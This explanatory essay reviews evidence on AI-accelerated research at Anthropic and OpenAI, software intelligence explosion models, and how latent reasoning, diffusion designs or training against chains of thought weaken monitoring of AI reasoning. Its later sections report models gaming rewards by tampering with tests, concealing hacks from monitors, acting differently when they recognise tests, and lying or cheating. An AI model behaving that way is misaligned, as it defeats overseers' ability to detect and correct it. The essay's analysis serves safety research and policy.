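The most worrying possibility is that AI systems sped up the research, though they are unlikely to have caused the break itself. If training takes three or four months, OpenAI must have chosen most of the methods for its February and March models during 2025, and METR believes that other factors mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, at least at Anthropic. AI could still have helped keep the loss falling through the rest of 2026, but OpenAI has not published enough to show whether it did.

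### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Much more evidence about AI assistance comes from Anthropic, where METR staff reviewed internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the usual figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

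The interval also leaves out some uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's team was not unanimous, and said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the most important cause of the speed-up. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The models improved only about twice as fast, which isn't surprising, because a researcher who works much faster may still have to wait for a training run.

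METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up relies partly on evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the missing material includes detailed estimates of AI's contribution, data on algorithmic improvements and intermediate measures of training. METR says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears in METR's account only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

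Some of the apparent speedup may also have been a one-time jump from a larger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, its largest type of model, with no lasting change in speed. He thinks the scores of newer internal models rule that out. dprkay fitted both a jump and a faster trend, and found that progress after Mythos was about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. On that reading, Anthropic did speed up, but by less than METR's main estimate.

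### Did Anthropic just adopt reinforcement learning later?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) answered METR with a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and for a while they were the best in the industry. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. If reinforcement learning had doubled the speed of progress everywhere and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later than OpenAI's.

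METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster does not answer this objection, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total compute grew at the same rate. METR itself thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also accepts that some of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, although he thinks AI assistance contributed more to it.

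However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the company's progress sped up. The objection from nostalgebraist therefore holds only if Anthropic did not use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale until later that year. That is plausible, since OpenAI increased its use of the method between o1 and o3, but Anthropic has not published the figures. Even if reinforcement learning caused the change in late 2025, AI assistance may have become the main reason progress stayed fast in 2026.

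Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the 80% figure in another way. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as for the training runs that produce finished models. When AI helps them to think of and program more experiments, a company has a good reason to give them more chips to run those experiments on. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

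rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

L is research labour, by people or AI, and R is the compute available for experiments. If R stays the same, L has to increase about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress, but doubling both is also enough. In that case, compute accounts for 45% of the speed-up and hiring for some of the rest. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half.

He has no record of the extra compute and infers it from Anthropic's incentives. Davidson writes that compute growth has not accelerated at all, though METR's public finding covers only training compute. Whether to credit compute or AI assistance is also partly a matter of convention. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, someone could reasonably credit the result to AI assistance. The distinction matters more for policy, since a government could restrict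 the compute used for experiments even if it could not stop researchers from using AI.

### What companies would have to publish

Plotting OpenAI's loss against training compute, as Raschka suggests, would help most with the pretraining question. Researchers could test the remaining explanations with a few other records, most of which the companies must already keep.

| Explanation | Data needed | What would support it |
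|---|---|---|
| More compute | OpenAI's loss and pretraining FLOP for each model | The 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones |
| Better algorithms or data | Old and new methods and datasets, tested with equal compute | The new ones reach a much lower loss |
| Delayed improvements | The date when OpenAI found each improvement | Most date from 2024 and 2025 |
| Later reinforcement learning at Anthropic | Reinforcement learning compute for each Claude model | It rose sharply in late 2025 |
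| AI assistance | Staff numbers, research compute and AI use, month by month | Progress sped up more than new staff and compute can explain |

Companies would also have to say how they measure improvements in algorithms. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson asks them to publish this because the choice of measure affects how large the gains from scale-dependent methods appear. METR has already seen Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, so someone outside the company has at least been able to check them.

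Some evidence will arrive even if the companies publish little more than they do now. If OpenAI was using up a backlog of research and spare chips, its loss should soon fall more slowly. At the 2026 rate, the loss would take about half a year to fall from 0.76 to the range of 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. If it kept falling that fast through 2027, the fall would be hard to explain as the delayed result of two slow years.

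## Could research alone advance AI if compute stood still?

Research would almost certainly keep improving AI for a while if compute stopped growing, but nobody knows how fast, because all the progress described so far happened while companies were adding chips every year. The most worrying possibility is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research and improve AI software faster and faster on the same hardware. If that can happen, a compute cap alone can't limit AI progress for long.

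Fixed compute could prevent research alone from advancing AI. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so adding researchers may achieve little without more chips. Many of the best methods also help mainly in large training runs, which nobody could scale up if compute stood still.

### The feedback loop and the parameter r

A company with a fixed number of chips could have AI systems do all its research. If they found a way to run each system on half the compute, the company could run twice as many, and this larger workforce would look for the next improvement. But they would find the easiest improvements first, so each one would take more work than the last. Progress would speed up if the workforce grew faster than the work needed for each improvement, and slow down if it didn't.

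Researchers describe this balance with a single number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a given result takes less compute. Research inputs are people, compute for experiments, or both. The growth rates are logarithmic, so r is 1 if inputs and efficiency each triple in a year.

The threshold is 1 because r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, with twice the workforce to do it. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the next takes about four months and the one after that three, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than two years. If r is 0.5, the doublings take six months, then a year, then two years. Real algorithms have limits, so even an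 r well above 1 would bring only a finite burst of progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even fully automated research can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, or if the researchers run short of something other than labour. An intelligence explosion is therefore not guaranteed, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

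### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists earlier estimates of r, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, while the ranges for chess and vision include values above and below 1.

His own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He measures efficiency mainly by the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score, since this determines how many AI researchers the available chips can run. That efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year.

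This r applies only to tasks that AI can already do, so Tadepalli adds a second condition for an explosion, which is that AI must take over new kinds of research work fast enough. Otherwise, the tasks left to humans will limit the pace of research. AI must also become more efficient fast enough, because the company has to spread the same chips across more tasks as AI takes them over. He estimates from METR's time horizons that AI is taking over new tasks more than three times as fast as it needs to, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion because the underlying data are old and noisy.

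The result depends heavily on what counts as a research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, while Cunningham and colleagues also include experiment compute and estimate that total research inputs triple every year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth by that figure gives an r of about 0.84, which is below the threshold. The result depends just as much on the efficiency estimate. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, r would be 0.75 using the 1.9-fold annual gain that Patel and Han measured, and 2.7 using Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold.

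Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that AI researchers need for their experiments and for training the models they design, and a shortage of either could stop an explosion. The model does count the compute that runs the researchers themselves.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Researchers with few chips can plan their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and drop bad ideas sooner. At some point, though, they have to find out whether an idea works. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They use a standard formula from economics:

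F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research, K the compute for experiments, L the labour of people or AI, and γ the weight of compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other.

Suppose labour grows tenfold while compute for experiments stays the same, and γ is 0.45. The table shows how effective research changes at different values of σ.

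| σ | Effect of ten times the labour | Effect of unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold increase | 2.2-fold increase |
| 1 | 3.5-fold increase | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 5-fold increase | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, a lack of compute limits progress no matter how many AI researchers are added. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as AI advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because it would mean that human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

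To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs must be easy to substitute for each other. This method gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would allow an explosion.

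But frontier models grew too, and an experiment close to the frontier needs more compute every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with K as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. Such experiments had become more expensive relative to wages. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically no different from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the company also runs more experiments.

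So the same 27 observations support opposite answers depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier, which the data don't show. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The exact fraction doesn't affect the result, but they say their second estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over time. The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, when they calculate the price of compute differently.

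### How much compute past discoveries took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, lists 36 improvements to pretraining that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original paper and worked out how powerful the hardware was.

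Many of the inventions needed little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a twenty-millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and ran on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 inventions needed almost no FLOP, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers didn't have to train a model to check whether the answer changed. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, which divides a model's training data and memory among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

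Barnett then estimated that about half of the 36 inventions could still have appeared if nobody had been able to use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s at once. He concluded that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The count leaves out failed experiments and later checks that an invention still helps in a large model, so the research used more computing power than the count shows. But the researchers had no reason to save computing power and could probably have managed with less. A more basic problem is that half of the inventions may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Barnett counts them all equally, although the transformer alone has probably contributed more than most of the others combined.

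Inventions that need little compute may also be running out. Excluding those that needed almost none, the compute used for a typical invention grew 2.5-fold a year. Falling chip prices explain only a small part of this, since by Barnett's figures computing power per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical invention of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A strict limit on compute would then hinder far more research than it would have in the past. But the trend might exist only because researchers use whatever chips they have.

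### When a method pays off only with scale

A discovery made with little compute can still need a large training run to produce much benefit. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, so the past rate of algorithmic progress partly reflects the growth of training runs. An earlier version of their paper, summarised by Forethought, put the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but at only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed level, efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every seven. This roughly halves r, which would take the language-model estimate of 1.89 to just below 1.

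Even the 155-fold gain comes almost entirely from the transformer, which developers already have. If compute were frozen at today's level, they would need to find new methods. Forethought points out that this might be easier than history suggests, because few people have ever been able to look for methods that work best at today's scale. Scale-dependence could therefore mean either slower or faster progress under a freeze.

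Cunningham and colleagues use two small formulas to show how a freeze could stop progress altogether. Researchers usually assume that

C = A × T

where C is a model's capability, A the quality of its algorithms and T its training compute. Better algorithms then always help. In an extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T

the algorithms help only up to the point where A equals T. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to a million achieves nothing more, because C can't exceed T². Automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms without getting a better model, until somebody added compute. If T doubled, the ceiling would quadruple.

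The second formula is an illustration, not a fit to data. Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reason to doubt that it describes a world with fixed compute. Companies may have found methods that favour large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. The methods found so far may therefore reflect what researchers were looking for more than what they could have found.

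In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) and his team added three well-known improvements to a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Together, these helped as much as a 3.5-fold increase in compute, so some progress is possible without scale. He estimates the gain from the transformer and other compute-dependent methods at 10- to 50-fold or more, and guesses that these methods account for about 99% of the total historical gain. But his team trained models at only one small size and relied on published work to decide which methods need scale.

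The line between the two groups is also less clear than this suggests. Josephson counts the transformer as compute-dependent, meaning it brings little or no benefit in small models. Yet in the results that Forethought summarises, it already beat the older networks 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷. Researchers could therefore have seen its advantage in a small experiment, even if they couldn't have told how much it would grow.

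Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a similar point against Josephson's view. He argues that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson answers that leading companies now call an experiment on hundreds of H100s "small", and that this is large enough to show which methods will benefit from scale. That is a fair answer about past progress, but if compute stopped growing, the companies would still have those H100s and could keep running such experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the paper behind Josephson's essay, adds that companies with a lot of compute may also be the best placed to find methods that don't need scale, because they can search more widely.

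### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known case of research making up for missing chips is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. American export controls kept the company from buying the best chips, so it used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours. Willison points out in *deepseek v3* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about 11 times as many. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek reported that its model beat other open models and came close to the best closed ones.

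Most of the saving seems to come from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Llama uses all of its 405 billion, which is 11 times as many. By the 6ND rule, DeepSeek's run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Meta's took about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is also 11 times as many. The two companies therefore got nearly the same number of useful operations out of each chip-hour. DeepSeek's other methods, such as doing much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, probably helped its weaker chips nearly match Meta's.

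DeepSeek used an existing design called mixture-of-experts. Researchers had applied it to language models in 2017, and Meta knew about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose an ordinary transformer to keep training as stable as possible. Part of the 11-fold difference therefore reflects Meta's willingness to use more computing power for an easier run. DeepSeek also improved its model with answers from its own reasoning model. Neither company's total of chip-hours includes earlier experiments.

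The evidence suggests that DeepSeek's main method, mixture-of-experts, needed scale, at least in part. The two studies of such models that Forethought cites both found that the saving grows with compute, and Josephson says that the most important of DeepSeek's methods work best at scale. Although DeepSeek's run was small compared with Meta's, it took more than six times as much compute as Gopher, which had been one of the largest models in the world three years earlier.

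DeepSeek also benefited from research elsewhere. It had developed only five of the 17 inventions that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and some of the others came from organisations whose compute was still growing. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a company with limited chips can make up for an 11-fold disadvantage within months, which matters a great deal for any cap just above the frontier. It doesn't show that progress would continue at that rate if everybody's compute stood still.

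### Davidson's reply on scale-dependence

In November 2026, Davidson accepted that scale-dependent methods make an explosion less likely, but argued that the effect is probably small. The effect depends on how AI companies measure their progress, which he guessed they do every few months or every year.

He uses made-up numbers to explain the problem. A mixture-of-experts design might be worth a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Someone who discovers it when training runs are small, but measures its benefit only once they are much larger, will record the factor of 4. Much of that gain came from the added compute, which an explosion on fixed hardware would lack.

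Over a short interval compute grows much less, so the error is smaller. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. The company can measure the gain without extra compute by also training a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the true gain is a factor of 2.5. Both sets of methods include the transformer, so its growing advantage over earlier networks no longer counts as new progress.

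This is a good answer to anyone who would simply halve r, but it applies to figures that companies don't publish. Many public estimates need a much larger correction because they cover several years, over which compute grew a thousandfold or more. Even a small correction could move r across the threshold, because the estimates are so close to it. In Davidson's example, whose numbers are only illustrative, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter. That would lower an r of 1.2, the central estimate he published with Houlden, to about 0.9.

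### How strong is the loop today?

As long as people still do part of the research, whether progress would sustain itself depends on both r and how much each improvement in AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues calculated from public data that, with r at about 1, an increase of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise a company's total research effort by at least 15% for progress to sustain itself.

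They compared this with reports from Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Staff later said that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over those 16 points. The reported fourfold increase is well below that and probably an overestimate, so the loop did not yet seem strong enough to sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

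AI may also run out of easy improvements. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors compete. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Humans kept making progress, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, but they illustrate what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which AI quickly improves the parts of a system it is good at and is then limited by the rest. If two steps of training each use half of the compute, eliminating the compute used by one only doubles the overall efficiency.

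METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, led Davidson to revise his view. He divides the loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, and the third slightly stronger.

A shortage of compute would block the second step. Davidson argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress, although compute has not grown faster. If the lack of experiments were a severe bottleneck, the extra labour should have made little difference. He concludes that the evidence rules out the strongest versions of the objection but not a bottleneck that appears later, which he always found more plausible. A doubling is consistent with the table above even with σ at 0.5, where the ceiling is 2.2.

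There are two reasons to be more cautious than Davidson about this step. Anthropic may have given its researchers more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli argues. Its compute was also still growing, even if no faster than before, so its faster progress doesn't show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson himself says the evidence provides little information about scale-dependence, except that METR saw no foreseeable bottlenecks, and that an explosion "could go either way". He adds that fully automated research would make progress two or three times as fast even without an explosion.

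Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that companies could learn much more by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and comparing what they achieve. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. To measure how much the gains from new methods depend on scale, companies would also have to train models with their newest methods at last year's scale, as Davidson proposes.

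## Would a new architecture be harder to make safe?

A new architecture would probably be harder to make safe at first, because much of today's safety work relies on language models doing most of their difficult reasoning in ordinary words and having learned how to behave largely by imitating people. But training can weaken both features even when the transformer architecture stays the same, and some new designs might be easier to check.

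The essay *how hard a problem is alignment* says its author has become less pessimistic over the past five years or so, mainly because of the properties of language models and the progress researchers have made in aligning them (getting their aims to match what people want). The author still guesses that only 10% to 20% of the work is done. Anyone who reasons this way should become more worried again if a different kind of system replaced language models.

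### Why people can read a model's reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why a reasoning model's written steps, called its chain of thought, are informative. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and results from the last layers can get back to the first ones only through a token that the model writes and then reads. A long series of steps that build on each other therefore has to go through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply large numbers. The words also tend to keep their usual meanings, because the model learned them from human writing.

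Models often write out their reasoning even on easier tasks that don't require it. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less reliable than the need to write out reasoning on harder tasks, since a later model might lose it. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it puts little pressure on a model to write reasoning that looks good.

In March 2025 OpenAI tested how useful this text is. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o, given only a suitable prompt, was very effective at spotting reward hacking by reading the reasoning a frontier model produced during training. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program.

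Readable reasoning also makes other safety tests more trustworthy. Researchers can give a system of any architecture a task and watch what it does. But models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and researchers have often discovered this by reading the models' reasoning.

Models need written reasoning less than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in AISI's report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected.

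*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers outside OpenAI also think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI was trying a new technique that reveals less of a model's thinking. Part of the change may come from scale alone, since larger transformers can do more reasoning internally.

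### Designs that reason in numbers

A transformer loses most of the information in a long list of numbers each time it reduces the list to a single token. Latent reasoning models avoid this loss by feeding the numbers straight back into the network. Because these models might never have to express their reasoning in words, Korbak and colleagues list such designs among the main threats to keeping AI reasoning readable.

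It is uncertain whether leading companies will adopt them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lost information gives developers a reason to switch. But pretraining makes models so good at reasoning in words that moving them to something better would probably take a lot of further training.

Researchers have had some success translating the numbers back into text. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that a simple linear formula could reconstruct the written steps with high accuracy in models with up to eight billion parameters. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted bad behaviour in a model. A probe, a small program trained to recognise patterns in a network's internal numbers, detected the bad reasoning even when the model's answer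 looked fine.

Both results may be too encouraging. Many latent reasoning models learn by compressing written reasoning, so it isn't surprising that researchers can recover the text. A model that developed internal reasoning through reinforcement learning might use steps that have no simple translation. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that researchers can also misinterpret what they find. Some had seen signs that latent models explore several solutions at once, but similar patterns appeared in comparison models that didn't feed their numbers back, and even in untrained models, which can't reason.

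### Which methods have carried over?

The most thorough test of a new design is Google DeepMind's study of DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model. Engels and colleagues compared it with Gemma 4, the ordinary language model it is based on. DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all together, usually in 12 to 16 rounds and at most 48. Each round passes the current draft and a list of numbers for each position in the text to the next round.

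The researchers measured opaque serial depth, the longest chain of calculation a model can do without passing through something people can read. Their upper estimate was 21,235 steps for Gemma 4 and 608,016 for DiffusionGemma, almost 29 times as many, if nobody can read the numbers passed between rounds.

They then tested whether people could read them. At each position, they kept only the information about tokens the model gave a probability above 3%. The model did just as well on tests of mathematics, science and programming, so it didn't seem to need the rest. Even in the first round, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at or near that position. If these tokens count as readable, the depth falls to 23,571 steps, only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. Monitors also learned about as much from DiffusionGemma's written output as from Gemma 4's.

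It was harder to follow how the model reached an answer. When asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and to give the answer before the reasoning, it first wrote 9, then filled in the reasoning below and corrected the answer to 8. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of certain 3s. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers and only then replaced it. Someone who saw only the finished text would not know that the model had needed the 3.

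Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on how Google built and trained DiffusionGemma. Its design and training keep the numbers close to those that represent actual words, but a large amount of reinforcement learning could change that. The model also writes longer texts in blocks, one after another, so much of its reasoning still happened in the usual order.

A few other methods have worked on different architectures. In activation patching, researchers copy internal numbers from one run of a model into another to find out which parts affect the answer. Engels and colleagues cite a study that used it on Mamba, the state-space model, and found the parts that identify who receives something in a sentence. Researchers had already found such parts in a transformer. Opaque serial depth can be calculated for any network, although someone still has to find out which of its internal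 states are readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two scores, for how clear the reasoning is and how much of it the text covers, but both require written reasoning.

All of these designs are still closely related to today's language models and learn from text. There is much less evidence about systems such as LeCun's world models, and none about a brain-like AI, since nobody has built one. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It says that a safety case based on reading a model's reasoning works only if advanced AIs keep resembling language models with readable reasoning. If the reasoning weren't readable, developers might be able to train a second model to translate it, but they would then have to show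 that the translations were accurate.

### Losing readability on the same architecture

Developers can also make a model's reasoning less informative by rewarding the model for what it writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the system that assigned rewards could see the model's reasoning. During training, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

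Someone who counted only how often the model mentioned hacking would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The drop in mentions therefore seems to have come from letting the reasoning affect the reward, with no change in architecture.

Other companies have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward system and went unnoticed for a long time. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI also let its graders see some models' reasoning, but presented evidence that this did no damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences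 of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The harm may depend on how strongly the reasoning affects the reward.

Training can also make a model's reasoning more readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports gains both for models whose reasoning had become less informative and for models without that problem. It is not yet clear whether the gains would survive further training. The paper treats missing information as the most serious kind of failure, because even a perfect reader can't recover what the reasoning leaves out.

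A rule that allowed only approved architectures would therefore not be enough to keep reasoning readable. Developers would also have to control how they train those architectures and keep testing the resulting models.

### Would a brain-like AI care about people?

Reading a system's reasoning can reveal bad aims, but it does not give the system good ones. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to arrive suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that unless someone invents new safety methods, this AI would pursue its goals with complete indifference to whether people live or die.

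The argument rests on a difference in how the two kinds of system learn. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate people directly. If a person wrote a certain word, the model becomes more likely to write the same word in that situation. When people write something kind, it usually isn't the first step of a ruthless plan, so Byrnes thinks we can mostly take the kindness of a model that imitates them at face value.

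A brain-like agent would learn facts from watching people, but it wouldn't pick up their desires. In Byrnes's example, it sees a man queue for ice cream and learns that people who queue get ice cream. It would join the queue only if it already wanted some. Its desires would come from its reward function, the code that scores its behaviour during reinforcement learning. Because code has no common sense, it can reward behaviour its developers didn't intend. Byrnes mentions a program that learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose. He also expects the agent to keep learning on its own after its developers have tested it, which would make the tests less reliable.

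People are a counterexample, since human brains learn from rewards and most people care about others. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which make kindness and fitting in feel rewarding in themselves. He studies how to write something similar into a reward function, but considers the problem unsolved.

Language models also have this problem, as Byrnes accepts, because reinforcement learning already weakens the habits they get from human text. Training on checkable tasks reinforces whatever succeeds, and he cites users' reports that early reasoning models lied and cheated more than the models before them. He compares this to an exchange rate, with developers trading some good behaviour for competence. Better training tasks could improve the rate, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate the loss. He also expects that a language model would need far more of this training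 to become superintelligent.

Safety therefore depends on how much of a system's behaviour comes from human examples and how much from rewards, and that balance can change without a new architecture. A language model trained mostly by reinforcement learning could have many of the faults Byrnes predicts, while a brain-like system that also learned from human text, as Greenblatt expects, might avoid some of them. Byrnes's argument is untested theory, but it is a good reason not to assume that the next kind of AI will be as easy to work with as a chatbot.

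### Designs meant to be safer

LeCun argues that his designs would be easier to control than language models, because people would write the goals and limits explicitly and the system would choose only actions it predicts will satisfy them. The Tetris program illustrates the difficulty, because it did exactly what its written goal rewarded but not what its designer intended.

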